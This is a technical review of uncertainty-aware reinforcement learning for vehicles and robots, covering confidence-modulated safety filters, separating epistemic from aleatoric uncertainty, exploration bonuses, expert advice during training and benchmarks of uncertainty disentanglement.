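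Borquez and Fisac (2026) avoid the problem in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* by changing λ instead of adding a slack. When h is 10, a λ of 0.08 requires the next value of h to be at least 9.2, while a λ of 0.55 requires only 4.5. When h is 0, both require the next value to be at least 0. Confidence therefore affects how quickly the vehicle may approach the boundary, but the vehicle cannot cross it as long as the filter's assumptions hold.

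They tested this in October on a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car. The driving policy had trained on five tracks with gentle left-hand corners and then drove on three with sharper corners, some of them to the right. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct the policy's observations, supplied the confidence score. When it reconstructs an unfamiliar observation badly, the filter lowers λ. In half the tests, the track was more slippery than the filter assumed. Each method drove 60 laps under each condition.

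| Filter | Laps completed, expected grip | Lap time | Laps completed, low grip | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 23.6 s | 0 | – |
| Fixed, λ = 0.08 | 60 | 31.4 s | 60 | 31.3 s |
| Fixed, λ = 0.55 | 60 | 30.4 s | 48 | 31.9 s |
| Depends on confidence | 60 | 30.2 s | 60 | 30.8 s |

Both filters completed every lap. The adaptive one was slightly faster, but the strict one added only 1.2 seconds, about 4%, at the expected grip. A fixed conservative constraint evidently does not always reduce performance as much as it did at the Tongji intersection. The racing car had no traffic to wait for, and its policy had learned to drive before the filter was added.

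The autoencoder couldn't detect the slippery surface. As Borquez and Fisac point out, the filter became stricter in the right places because the sharp corners were both unfamiliar and where low grip mattered most. The score would have stayed high on an icy patch of a familiar straight. They describe the results as preliminary.

### Separated, then added

RUDC estimates the two kinds of uncertainty separately, using only the worst quarter of each critic's return distribution. The epistemic part is the standard deviation of the critics' CVaR values. The aleatoric part measures the spread of returns within each critic's worst quarter, averaged over the critics. The slack, however, depends only on their combined size:

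σ = √(σ²_epistemic + σ²_aleatoric)

This sum doesn't distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, as situations A and B from the first section show. The figures here are again an analysis, not results from the paper. In A, all three critics predict a 10% chance of collision, so collisions make up 40% of the worst quarter of outcomes. The spread within that quarter is 9.8. The critics agree, so the epistemic part is zero and the total is also 9.8. In B, two critics predict no collisions and the third predicts 30%, enough to fill its worst quarter. No critic has any spread in its tail, so the total is just the epistemic part, which is 9.4 as in the first section.

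With the illustrative settings from the braking table, the required braking in A and B differs by only about 0.2 m/s². The rule is slightly looser in B, where the critics give conflicting estimates of whether the crossing is dangerous.

Adding the two parts seems reasonable. A filter has to decide within a tenth of a second, and the source of the uncertainty may not matter for that decision. A car may need extra room both around an erratic driver and in a situation it has never encountered. Developers can still use the separate estimates to find out why a car slowed down.

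The sum fits less well with Li and colleagues' stated purpose of intervening more when the policy is unreliable. In A the critics' estimated odds may be exactly right, and the policy already accounts for bad outcomes through CVaR, so tightening the barrier as well counts the same randomness twice. In B the policy really is unreliable, because nobody knows which critic is right.

Random traffic can also hide a lack of knowledge. If the aleatoric part is 9 and the epistemic part, the disagreement between the critics, triples from 1 to 3, the total grows by only 5%, from 9.1 to 9.5.

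A more serious problem is that spread in the tail does not measure danger. Suppose every critic predicts a 30% chance of collision. The worst quarter of each predicted distribution then consists entirely of collisions, so there is no spread or disagreement and the total uncertainty is 0. With the illustrative settings, the slack reaches its maximum of 0.5, and a car that should brake at 2.9 m/s² may accelerate at 2.2 m/s². A well-trained policy would avoid this crossing because its CVaR is −10, but the filter is meant for cases where the policy selects a bad action. Real critics predict smoother distributions, so the total would not be exactly 0, but it could still be low when the whole tail is equally bad.

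The 2025 version instead took a weighted average of the two parts, giving more weight to whichever was unusually high compared with its own recent values. This is a reasonable way to notice unusual disagreement, but the average can fall when weight shifts to the smaller part. Suppose the aleatoric part is 9 and the epistemic part is 1, both at typical levels. The weights are equal and the average is 5. If the epistemic part rises to 1.5, far above its usual range, its weight increases to about 62% and the average drops to 4.3, so the rule becomes looser even though the critics disagree more than usual.

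Both versions also have to convert uncertainty about returns into a distance. The return includes rewards for reaching the destination, following the lane and driving smoothly, so a car that may have to wait for either five or fifteen seconds has uncertain returns even if it is in no danger. *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (Liao and Yang, 2026) instead applies CVaR to the rate of change of the barrier function, so the uncertainty concerns the quantity that the barrier limits. Its controller estimates the noise in the vehicle's behaviour while driving and adjusts the margin to match. The guarantee is a probability for each step, which is harder to interpret for a whole trip. If every step had an independent 1% chance of a violation, then at ten steps per second the chance of at least one violation in ten seconds would be about 63%.

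The experiments with RUDC and USDC do not show which kind of uncertainty should move the margin, because their ablations remove the barrier or stop it from adapting, but never make it adapt to only one of the two estimates. A direct test would train one agent whose slack depends on epistemic uncertainty and another whose slack depends on aleatoric uncertainty, with percentiles recalculated so that both relax the rule equally often. A third agent with a constant slack of the same average size would show whether the margin needs to depend on uncertainty at all.

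## Uncertainty as a reason to explore or to ask an expert

A barrier that tightens in unfamiliar traffic protects the car now, but it also keeps the car from collecting the data it needs to learn about such traffic. *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning* (Radic Webster and Flach, 2021) gives an example of this conflict. Its planner uses an ensemble of models to predict where each sequence of actions leads, and it penalises sequences whose predictions have high variance. The agent stayed in regions it knew, without any explicit constraint, but it earned less reward.

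An exploration bonus instead rewards the agent for entering uncertain situations. This makes sense only for epistemic uncertainty. A truck that received a bonus for every unpredictable return would keep going back to the blind corner, even after it had nothing left to learn there. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that some existing bonuses can fail to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty.

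### Three bridges over lava

Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, built a planner that seeks epistemic uncertainty and avoids aleatoric uncertainty. It looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest value of

expected task cost + wₐ Σ √(aleatoric variance) − wₑ Σ √(epistemic variance) + wₛ · (number of steps with P(violation) > δ)

The sums run over the steps of the plan. The weight wₐ penalizes randomness, and wₑ rewards visits to states that the agent can't yet predict. The last term adds a large penalty for every step at which the predicted chance of entering a forbidden region exceeds δ.

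The predictions come from an ensemble of neural networks, each of which outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. For each candidate plan, the planner simulates many random futures, switching between networks along the way. It estimates aleatoric uncertainty as the average variance the networks predict in these futures. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, it also runs each network forward without noise and measures how much the networks' outputs differ, so that random scatter doesn't count as disagreement.

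We can see the effect of separate weights by applying the formula to the returns, instead of states, in situations A and B from the first section, with wₐ and wₑ set to 1. In A, the standard deviations are 6 (aleatoric) and 0 (epistemic), so uncertainty adds 6 to the cost. In B, they are about 5.3 and 2.8, so uncertainty adds only 5.3 − 2.8 = 2.5. The planner therefore prefers B, where it can learn something. A planner that used the total variance would add or subtract 6 in both situations.

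The safety term treats A and B alike because the pooled chance of a collision is 10% in each. With δ = 5%, the planner would penalise both crossings heavily. Vlastelica and colleagues intend this, and write that separating the two uncertainties is neither required nor desirable for the safety term, because a violation does the same harm whatever made it hard to predict.

The main test is a maze in which a cube has to cross lava on one of three bridges. The upper bridge has walls but is the longest. The lower one is shorter and has no walls. The middle one is the shortest, but random gusts of wind can blow the cube off. PETS, an earlier planner that minimises only the expected cost, settled on the lower bridge and explored little else. With an epistemic bonus of wₑ = 0.05, the new planner explored much more of the maze.

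Vlastelica and colleagues then gave both planners the same model, trained on the data that the exploring agent had collected. This model captured more about the windy bridge, so PETS sometimes tried to cross it and reached the goal in only 58% of runs. Adding the aleatoric penalty raised the success rate to as much as 96%, but too large a penalty made the cube so cautious that it barely moved.

The paper calls separating the uncertainties essential but doesn't test a version that merges them. PETS has neither the bonus nor the penalty, so the gap between 58% and 96% measures the effect of penalising randomness. The case for separation in exploration rests on the argument that a merged bonus would keep the agent at the windy bridge, where the randomness never goes away. The argument is sound, but the experiments don't show how much a merged bonus would reduce performance in practice.

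The other three tasks use simulated robots with noisy controls, and none of the four involves road driving. With the aleatoric penalty, a running robot earned higher returns, and a robot arm slid a box along the table where its grip was unreliable, instead of lifting it. A four-legged robot almost always satisfied its safety constraint, with slightly lower accuracy. In the arm and four-legged tasks, the planner used the simulator's true dynamics instead of learned networks, so there was no epistemic uncertainty to explore.

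### Optimism inside a pessimistic limit

In *SOMBRL*, Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) tested optimism about epistemic uncertainty on a real radio-controlled car. Their agent maximises the reward plus λ times its epistemic uncertainty. They prove that, for sufficiently regular dynamics and a large enough λ, every policy's sum is very likely at least as high as its true return. The policy with the highest sum therefore either performs as well as predicted or is uncertain enough to be worth trying. The car learned a difficult parking manoeuvre in 20 attempts, fewer than the best earlier method needed.

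The guarantee bounds the total return that the agent loses while learning, compared with the best policy. This total grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks. But the guarantee doesn't limit how badly a single episode can go, and the objective contains no safety constraint. This is acceptable when a crash would do little harm, as with a toy car in a car park.

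*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) had already studied exploration with such a limit. Its agent seeks the trajectories with the most epistemic uncertainty, but only among policies that stay within a cost budget under the most pessimistic plausible model. In the earlier example, two models predicted costs of 0.05 and 0.25 for an action, and the budget was 0.20. The agent is not allowed to try that action, because one plausible model puts it over the budget. It has to explore permitted behaviour until new data bring the higher prediction within the budget.

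This method needs at least one policy that developers know from the start to be safe. With such a policy and some assumptions about the dynamics, As and colleagues prove that the agent very likely stays within its expected-cost budget in every episode. In a pendulum swing-up task, the agent incurred no safety cost while learning, whereas a version without the pessimistic limit violated the constraint. The agent with the limit ended with a lower reward.

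For tasks with camera images, they replaced the exact statistical model with neural networks, which contain no information about safety before training. They therefore allowed 200,000 warm-up steps in which violations didn't count. These steps made up less than 5% of the data, but a real vehicle would have to collect them on a closed track, with a safety driver, or in a simulator.

Waiting at the line is a safe starting policy for the truck, but it limits what the truck can learn. A critic learns the return of crossing mainly from the truck's own crossings. A traffic model can learn how fast cars approach while the truck waits, and a planner can then use the model to calculate whether a gap is long enough. The truck could thus reduce its epistemic uncertainty about speeding cars without driving in front of one, but it couldn't learn how drivers react to a truck that pulls out.

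### An expert at the intersection

An agent can also deal with an unfamiliar situation by handing over control to an expert. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, by Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), tests this during training at CARLA intersections without traffic lights. The expert is CARLA's rule-based traffic controller, which has access to the position of every vehicle. The agent has a camera and a laser scanner and chooses only its acceleration. After training, it drives without the expert.

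The agent's critic is an implicit quantile network with several outputs, or heads, that share one image-processing network but train on different subsets of the data. Abouelazm and colleagues compare two measures of epistemic uncertainty: the average Wasserstein distance between the return distributions of all pairs of heads, and the variance of the heads' CVaR values. They average both measures over all available actions to reflect how well the agent knows the situation.

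The aleatoric measure, the lower-tail variance of the averaged quantiles, concerns only the action that the agent is about to take. For the crossing in situations A and B, treating the three critics as heads and using α = 0.25, the measures give:

| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic, Wasserstein distance | 0 | 4 |
| Epistemic, variance of CVaR | 0 | 88.9 |
| Aleatoric, variance in the lower tail | 96 | 0 |

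These measures separate the two situations completely. But the aleatoric measure, like the tail spread in RUDC, falls to 0 when the whole lower tail consists of collisions.

The two epistemic measures are sensitive to different kinds of disagreement among the heads. If the heads agree about collisions but not about how soon a gap will open, the Wasserstein distance rises, while the variance of their CVaR values may hardly change. An agent that used the distance could therefore ask for help merely because it was unsure how soon a gap would open.

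The agent asks for advice when either type of uncertainty exceeds a chosen percentile of its own recent values. This avoids a fixed threshold, but the agent keeps asking even when its uncertainty is low. If the threshold is the 90th percentile and uncertainty stays at a steady level, it still exceeds the threshold on about a tenth of steps. A separate budget limits advice to a share of training, and without it the agent might never become independent.

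In the best version, the expert then drives for five steps, after which the agent must drive alone for at least five. An optional rule ends the advice early if the agent's own action seems better than the expert's. It treats the heads' CVaR values for each action as samples from a normal distribution and calculates the probability P that the agent's action has the higher value. Advice stops when

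P > λρᵗ

where t counts the steps of advice so far and ρ is below 1, so the requirement gets easier to meet. Take λ = ρ = 0.9 as an illustration. If the agent's action has a mean CVaR of 4 and the expert's 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, then P is 0.76 and the agent takes over after two steps. If the heads see no difference between the actions, P is 0.5 and the expert keeps control for all five.

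| Training method | Success, dense traffic | Success, densest traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile network without advice | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| Advice for one step at a time | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| Five steps, 25% budget | 69.4% | 57.7% |
| Five steps, 50% budget | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| Five steps, 75% budget | 64.2% | 47.1% |
| Five steps, 75% budget, early stopping | 72.1% | 59.3% |

All the versions with advice in this table use the variance of CVaR, which did slightly better than the Wasserstein distance. Abouelazm and colleagues report a gain in success of 5–7 percentage points over the quantile network, which they write as 5–7%. The best version gained 6.5 points in dense traffic and 5.4 in the densest, a relative gain of almost 10% in both. With three training runs per method and standard deviations of roughly 3 to 7 points, the improvement is plausible but not certain.

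Uncertainty alone can't explain the gain, because single-step advice used the same triggers and achieved nothing. One step of braking doesn't teach an agent how to give way. The study also has no version that calls the expert for five steps at random moments, so the benefit could come from watching complete manoeuvres, regardless of when the expert is called. It has no version that uses only one of the two triggers either.

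The aleatoric trigger can also make the critic underestimate risk. At a blind corner, whether a car is hidden is random to the agent but not to an expert that knows where every vehicle is. If the expert crosses only when the road is clear, it never collides. Suppose the agent would hit a hidden car in 10% of its own crossings, and half the crossings in its memory come from the expert. Only 5% of the crossings used to train the critic then end in a collision, so the critic learns half the true risk. Abouelazm and colleagues train the critic on the ordinary reward for the expert's actions so that the agent can surpass a poor expert, but this does not correct the bias, and they don't test whether it occurs.

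The paper presents the method as a way to make exploration safer, but its results cover only driving after training. It doesn't report how many crashes happened during training, which is what a developer would most need to know to train a real car this way.

Aleatoric uncertainty was also useful after training. In one test, the trained agent braked to a stop whenever its aleatoric uncertainty exceeded the 90th percentile from a validation set. This raised the success rate from 73.5% to 76.1% in dense traffic and from 60.7% to 67.2% in the densest traffic. In the densest traffic, the braking rule raised the success rate more than the expert had.

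### When a fixed schedule beats adaptive help

*When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?*, by Mehmet Haklidir (2026), includes one of the comparisons the CARLA study lacks. It uses a simulated highway where the agent, called the student, gets noisy observations with some vehicles missing, while a teacher network gets complete observations. During training, the student is penalized for deviating from an estimate of the teacher's action, and a coefficient λ sets the size of this penalty.

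The adaptive version raises λ towards 0.5 when five networks disagree about the student's next observation and lowers it towards 0.01 when they agree. Haklidir compared it with constant values of λ and, in the hardest condition, also with a λ that falls linearly during training. The figures are average returns.

| Help from the teacher | 10% of vehicles hidden | 25% hidden | 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
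| None | 136.6 | 81.9 | 75.2 |
| Constant, λ = 0.01 | 138.2 | 121.7 | 96.2 |
| Constant, λ = 0.1 | 114.2 | 117.0 | 105.6 |
| Adaptive | 138.8 | 126.6 | 89.2 |
| Straight-line decrease | – | – | 116.5 |

Adaptive help had the highest return with 10% and 25% of vehicles hidden, but those figures come from a single training run, and at 10% it barely beat a constant level of 0.01. With half the vehicles hidden, where every method had three runs, adaptive help did worse than both constant levels. The linear decrease did best, with a return of 103.3 even in its worst run.

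The runs vary so much that only large differences are meaningful. One adaptive run with half the vehicles hidden scored 98.8, and another with the same settings and random seed scored 134.0. That gap is larger than the difference between the best and worst forms of help in the last column. Even so, the result doesn't favor the ensemble, which adds about 25% to the computation and didn't beat a straight line.

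Haklidir found that the adaptive λ had dropped almost to its minimum after about 3,000 of the 50,000 steps. He attributes this to "observability blindness". A hidden vehicle appears as zeros both in the networks' inputs and in the student's future observations, which the networks learn to predict. Missing the vehicle therefore doesn't count as an error, and the networks' predictions soon agree.

He proposes training the networks to predict the full state, including the hidden vehicles, but hasn't tested this. It might only delay the problem, because with enough data all five networks would learn the same average position for a vehicle that the student can't see, and they would agree again. The remaining uncertainty would be aleatoric, which disagreement between the networks isn't supposed to measure. A network that also predicted a variance could detect it.

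Haklidir expects adaptive help to be worthwhile when uncertainty changes abruptly, for example when a vehicle emerges from a blind intersection. His simulator hides vehicles at random at every step, so no vehicle stays hidden for long and then appears. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the situations in which a schedule should fail.

### In a simulator and on the road

An agent that crashes in a simulator can simply be restarted, so it can freely seek out situations where its epistemic uncertainty is high. The bonus in *Mind the Uncertainty* and Lag-U's encouragement to explore during training both suit this stage. An all-knowing expert that responds instantly is also suitable, provided that developers check what the agent learns from it at blind corners. The main requirement is that the bonus exclude aleatoric uncertainty.

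On a public road, an exploration bonus for unfamiliar situations would reward a truck for pulling out in front of a speeding car. Exploration there has to stay within limits that either hold even if the agent's optimistic models are wrong, as in ActSafe, or loosen only as the agent becomes more confident, as with RACER's speed limit. Both methods need safe behaviour to start from, and their experiments use simulated tasks and a small car without traffic.

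Expert help is easier to justify than exploration on a real vehicle, because the agent hands over control in an unfamiliar situation and still gets data from it. Hu and colleagues tried this with their indoor robot over nine rounds of driving and further training. When an obstacle cut across the robot's path, the expert stopped abruptly, but the robot eventually learned to pass behind the obstacle. Its training gives more weight to expert actions that the critics rate above the robot's own, so it didn't have to copy the abrupt stop. However, the robot drove at about 0.4 m/s. A truck at 15 m/s covers 30 metres in the two seconds that a person might need to take over, so it would have to ask for help early or slow down first.

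In both settings, aleatoric uncertainty is a reason for caution, not exploration. A rule that stops the vehicle when estimated aleatoric uncertainty is high, like the one in the CARLA study, requires no experiments in traffic. Like the truck's backup policy, it still requires a safe place to stop and a tested threshold.

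## A bus fleet and the difficulty of separating the two uncertainties

An agent that seeks out epistemic uncertainty and avoids aleatoric uncertainty must tell them apart. In *RE-SAC*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) tried to build such an agent for a simulated bus line. In March they reported that an agent can fail completely if it mistakes random traffic for missing data, and that theirs avoids this by treating the two risks separately. In October's revision, they no longer claim to have shown that their agent separates the two uncertainties.

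### Holding a bus at a stop

The line has 22 stops, and a bus leaves each terminal every six minutes from 6 a.m. to 7 p.m. Passenger arrivals and traffic speeds vary at random. A late bus finds more passengers waiting, takes longer to load and falls further behind, while the bus behind it catches up. To prevent this bunching, the agent decides at each stop how long a bus should wait after its passengers have boarded. Its inputs are the bus, the stop, the direction, the time of day, the traffic speed and the gaps to the buses ahead and behind. The reward is highest when both gaps match the timetable.

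Many agents with several critics lower the value of an action when the critics disagree about it. Zhang and colleagues argue that this backfires in very random traffic. If noise makes the critics disagree, the agent lowers the value as though data were missing, although more data would not make the traffic less random. The lowered value then enters the training targets for earlier states and lowers their values too.

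RE-SAC, their agent, extends soft actor-critic (SAC), usually with ten critics. Without SAC's bonus for varied actions, its training target is

y = r + γ (Q̄ − λₑ · Var(Q) − λₐ · Σ|w|)

Here Q̄ is the critics' average prediction for the next action, and Var(Q) is their disagreement, which represents epistemic risk. The last term sums the absolute values of the network's weights and is meant to guard against aleatoric risk. Smaller weights reduce the effect of small random changes in traffic on the predicted value.

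The actor also avoids actions the critics disagree about, because it maximises Q̄ minus twice the critics' standard deviation. In situation A from the first section, the critics agree and crossing keeps its value of 8. In B, the standard deviation is about 2.8, so the value drops to 2.3. A truck for which waiting is worth 5 would cross in A and wait in B.

The weight term can't indicate where traffic is most random, because at any moment it is the same number for every stop and every holding time. Subtracting a constant c at every step lowers all values by up to γc/(1 − γ), or 99c with RE-SAC's γ of 0.99, but doesn't change which action is best in a task that goes on indefinitely. The term can improve decisions only by making the critics smoother. RE-SAC therefore estimates epistemic uncertainty but has no estimate of aleatoric uncertainty to compare it with.

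### What two more training runs changed

In the March version, RE-SAC reached a total reward of about −400,000, compared with −550,000 for SAC. With only the weight penalty, RE-SAC did no better than SAC, and with only the disagreement penalty, its reward collapsed to −1.2 million during training. Zhang and colleagues took the collapse as confirmation that noise shows up in ensemble variance as if it were missing data.

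The October version adds two training runs and two simple controllers that do not learn. Rewards are in thousands, and values closer to zero are better.

| Controller | End of training, three runs | Evaluation, two new runs |
|---|---|---|
| RE-SAC, 5 critics | −569 | −557 |
| RE-SAC, 10 critics | −435 | −446 |
| RE-SAC, 20 critics | −434 | −441 |
| SAC | −504 | −482 |
| Weight penalty only | −519 | −554 |
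| Disagreement penalty only | −926 | −863 |
| No holding (one test run) | – | −841 |
| Simple holding rule (one test run) | – | −437 |

RE-SAC still beats SAC with 10 or 20 critics. It now does worse than SAC on average with five, which was among the best settings in March, and its results vary widely between runs. The version with only the disagreement penalty scores below a controller that never holds a bus, though this is partly due to one especially bad run.

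The simple rule holds a bus for half the difference between the gap behind it and the gap ahead, up to a minute. If the bus ahead is 330 seconds away and the one behind is 390 seconds away, the bus waits 30 seconds. This rule scored about as well as the best learned agents. It reduced bunching from 13.4% of decisions to 0.7%, though passengers spent 12.2 minutes on the bus instead of 10.9. Zhang and colleagues therefore present their results as evidence about stable training and do not claim to beat every handmade controller.

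They also ran controlled tests to find out why values collapse. SAC normally guards against overestimates by using the lower of two critics' predictions in its target. With ten critics, the lowest prediction can be far too low. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, it lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. Replacing the lowest prediction with the average improved the reward and made the values more accurate in all three runs. Adding the weight penalty lowered the reward in all three.

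These tests support a simpler explanation than confusion between the two uncertainties. Noise scatters the critics' predictions, and a rule that always picks the lowest prediction turns that scatter into pessimism. Zhang and colleagues now describe the collapse of the version with only the disagreement penalty as an observed failure, not as proof that the variance identifies noise. In the algorithm they printed in March, all critics train on the same batch towards the same target, so a noisy reward pushes their predictions in the same direction. Neural networks can still respond differently to the same noisy reward, but noise would make the critics disagree more readily if each trained on different data.

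In March, Zhang and colleagues reported that RE-SAC reduced the error of its value estimates by up to 62% in rare states, with an average error of 1,647 compared with 4,343 for SAC. But for each state, they used whichever of RE-SAC's critics was closest to the actual return. An agent on the road can't choose its critic this way, because it doesn't know the return in advance. Choosing the best of ten independent, equally inaccurate guesses would cut the average error by about 85% if the errors were normally distributed. The advantage is smaller with real critics because their errors are similar to one another.

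A driving study gives some support to the practical warning against relying on disagreement alone. Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2023), in *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration*, found that an agent guided only by epistemic uncertainty did much worse in a highway simulator. They also argue that simply adding the aleatoric and epistemic estimates leads to excessive risk-taking during exploration.

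### How noise turns into disagreement

Suppose each critic estimates the value of the crossing in situation A by averaging the returns it was trained on. Single returns have a standard deviation of 6, so after n crossings the averages scatter with a standard deviation of 6/√n. After nine crossings the scatter is 2, and RE-SAC's actor would value the crossing at 8 − 4 = 4, below the 5 for waiting. After 100 crossings the scatter is 0.6 and the value is 6.8, so the truck crosses.

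The disagreement after nine crossings correctly reflects a lack of data, because a random crossing takes more data to predict well than a predictable one. Contamination begins when the disagreement stops shrinking. If each update moves a critic's prediction a fifth of the way towards the new return, old returns lose their influence and the scatter settles at 2. The truck then behaves as if it had seen only nine crossings, however many more it makes. Real networks usually take much smaller steps, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

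Learned targets add to the problem, because a critic learns the value of a state partly from predictions about the next one. Suppose two critics value a rare situation with a fast car at 10 and 4. If each trains on its own predictions, with a discount factor of 0.95, they value the approach to that situation at 9.5 and 3.8. They disagree about the approach even after training on it a million times. If both instead use a third network's prediction of 7, both learn 6.65 and agree, although the danger ahead is as uncertain as before.

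### How missing data turns into spread

The opposite error happens inside a single critic. Its quantile outputs should show how much returns vary, but an undertrained network gets each quantile wrong by a different amount, which also spreads the outputs apart. A crossing with a perfectly predictable return can then look random.

In *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Clements and colleagues address this with two networks, A and B, trained separately enough that their errors should be independent. If yᵢ is a network's output for quantile i, their estimates are

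aleatoric variance = covariance of yᵢ(A) and yᵢ(B) over the quantiles

epistemic variance = ½ · average of (yᵢ(A) − yᵢ(B))²

The covariance is high when the two networks' estimates are high and low at the same quantiles, as they should be if the spread is real. Independent errors tend to cancel out of the covariance and appear in the difference between the networks' estimates.

In the following example, each network has four quantiles and the errors are the same in both cases:

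| | Predictable return | Random return |
|---|---|---|
| True quantiles | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 4, 4, 12, 12 |
| Network A | 10, 6, 10, 6 | 6, 2, 14, 10 |
| Network B | 10, 6, 6, 10 | 6, 2, 10, 14 |
| True variance | 0 | 16 |
| Variance of network A's outputs | 4 | 20 |
| Aleatoric estimate (covariance) | 0 | 16 |
| Epistemic estimate | 4 | 4 |

Using one network's spread overstates the randomness by 4 in both cases. The covariance removes this excess and assigns it to epistemic uncertainty. The errors cancel exactly here because the example's numbers were chosen that way. With real networks they cancel only on average, and a single covariance can be negative, which is impossible for a true variance.

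Clements and colleagues prove that the two estimates are unbiased, but only for their own definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Under these definitions, more of the variance in situation B counts as epistemic than under the law of total variance.

They tested the idea in a small grid where an agent walks along a cliff to a goal. The ledge path has a mean return of 4.8, but the wind blows the agent off a ledge tile 5% of the time. The safe path always returns 4. Two agents subtracted half the estimated aleatoric standard deviation from the value of each action, and both learned to take the safe path. The agent that used a single network's spread for this estimate took longer to find it and fell more often over 30 training runs, probably because the safe path also looked random while it was unfamiliar.

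The method has two limits that matter for driving. First, both networks learn from the targets of a third network, so their difference measures uncertainty about one step of learning rather than the whole return, as in the example with the fast car. Second, the method depends on the two networks making independent errors. If both overestimate every quantile by 2, their difference is zero. If both predict too many collisions because they trained on the same unlucky crossings, the covariance counts the excess spread as randomness. Clements and colleagues found that the outputs of a network with 10 neurons per layer had strongly correlated errors. With 100 per layer, one network's epistemic estimate came close to that of a 20-member ensemble.

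### High correlations in image recognition

The largest tests of separation come from classification, where a network assigns an input to one of several categories. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Twelve of the methods produce a range of plausible predictions. A formula can split the uncertainty in these predictions into aleatoric and epistemic parts, using entropy in the same way as Xu and Liu's constraint network.

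For all twelve methods, the rank correlation between the two parts ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means that both put the images in the same order. On CIFAR-10, a collection of smaller pictures, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. The correlations would be lower if the parts measured different things, because an image that ranked high on one would often rank low on the other.

Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45, and they attribute the rest to the formulas. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary classifier's uncertainty and a measure of how far an image's features lie from the training data. The distance measure was the best at detecting corrupted images, but it had been tuned on corruptions of the same severity, and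 its advantage disappeared at the next severity level.

A low correlation isn't enough, either. Mucsányi and colleagues compared estimates of aleatoric uncertainty with how much human labellers disagreed about each image, and the correlation was only 0.37 to 0.46 for almost all methods. They conclude that developers should choose an estimator for a particular task, which is close to Bickford Smith and colleagues' advice to begin with the decision.

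### The defenders' reply

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that correlation is the wrong test. If the true uncertainties occur together, good estimates of them must be correlated. A crowded junction with aggressive drivers, for example, may be both more random than an empty road and rarer in the training data. An agent that rated it high on both counts would be right.

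This weakens the argument from correlation but doesn't fully answer it. Mucsányi and colleagues tried to measure the unavoidable part, and 0.45 is well below 0.78. However, they used the models' own epistemic estimates, whose reliability is in question, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

In their February 2026 version, de Jong and colleagues propose changing one uncertainty at a time. Each estimate should respond to changes in its own kind of uncertainty but not to changes in the other. Without the second requirement, total uncertainty would pass as an estimate of either kind, because it responds to both.

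They ran two experiments on four data sets (two of pictures, one of wine measurements and one of brain signals). In the first, they increased the share of the data used for training from 1% to 100%, which should lower only the epistemic estimate. In the second, they increased the share of randomly swapped labels from 0% to 100%, which should raise only the aleatoric estimate.

No method passed completely. The entropy formula's epistemic estimate fell with more data, as it should, and changed only slightly with swapped labels. But its aleatoric estimate also changed with the amount of data, with a correlation of about 0.6. On CIFAR-10, it usually rose as the data grew, plausibly because a network trained on very few pictures memorises them and makes overconfident predictions.

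They also tested a formula that takes the average of the networks' variances as aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of their means as epistemic uncertainty. This applies the law of total variance to the scores from which a classifier computes its probabilities. The formula did worse, and its epistemic estimate rose with label noise (correlation above 0.725). On ImageNet, an ensemble trained from scratch with the entropy formula did better. Its epistemic estimate met both requirements, but its aleatoric estimate still changed with the amount of data.

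The entropy formula also limits total uncertainty to 1 bit when there are two categories. If every network predicts 50%, the aleatoric part is already 1 bit, so the epistemic part has to be 0, even if the networks have seen no data. Variance has a similar limit in the crossing example. A return of +10 or −10 has a variance of at most 100, and the average variance reaches 100 only if every critic predicts an even chance of collision, in which case the epistemic part is again 0.

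How a network is trained may matter as much as the formula. In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) divide epistemic uncertainty among the categories. Each category's part is half the variance of its predicted probability, divided by the mean of that probability. In situation B, this would assign nine tenths of the uncertainty to the collision and one tenth to the safe crossing. When they trained the whole network with their Bayesian method, label noise affected the sum of these parts less than it affected the entropy formula's epistemic estimate. When they started from a network trained on other data, both measures got considerably worse. De Jong and colleagues also found that fine-tuned networks behave differently from networks trained from scratch.

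All these correlations come from classification and may not carry over to a driving agent. Instead of fixed labels, a critic learns from targets that change as it learns. Unlike a classifier, a driving agent also influences what data it collects, so a truck that becomes more cautious sees fewer risky crossings. However, a quantile critic learns the spread of returns directly, which could make its aleatoric estimate better than a classifier's. Only tests on driving agents can settle this, and they can use the same method of changing one uncertainty at a time.

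### Checks a driving team could run

A team could begin by saving a set of test situations, such as an ordinary gap, a blind corner and a fast car. It should also freeze the driving policy, because returns change when the truck drives differently. If traffic became more random and the truck learned to wait, returns could vary less, and a correct aleatoric estimate would fall. The team also has to keep the sensors and the network design fixed, since the boundary between the two uncertainties depends on them.

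For the first check, the team trains new critics on a tenth of the recorded crossings, then a third, then all of them, with more passes over the smaller sets so that each critic can fit its data. As the data grows, the epistemic estimate should fall and the aleatoric estimate should stay about the same. If the aleatoric estimate falls too, part of it came from incomplete learning. If it rises, the critics with little data probably predicted too narrow a range of outcomes. The added data has to include crossings with a fast car if that is the situation being checked, because ordinary traffic may reveal little about it.

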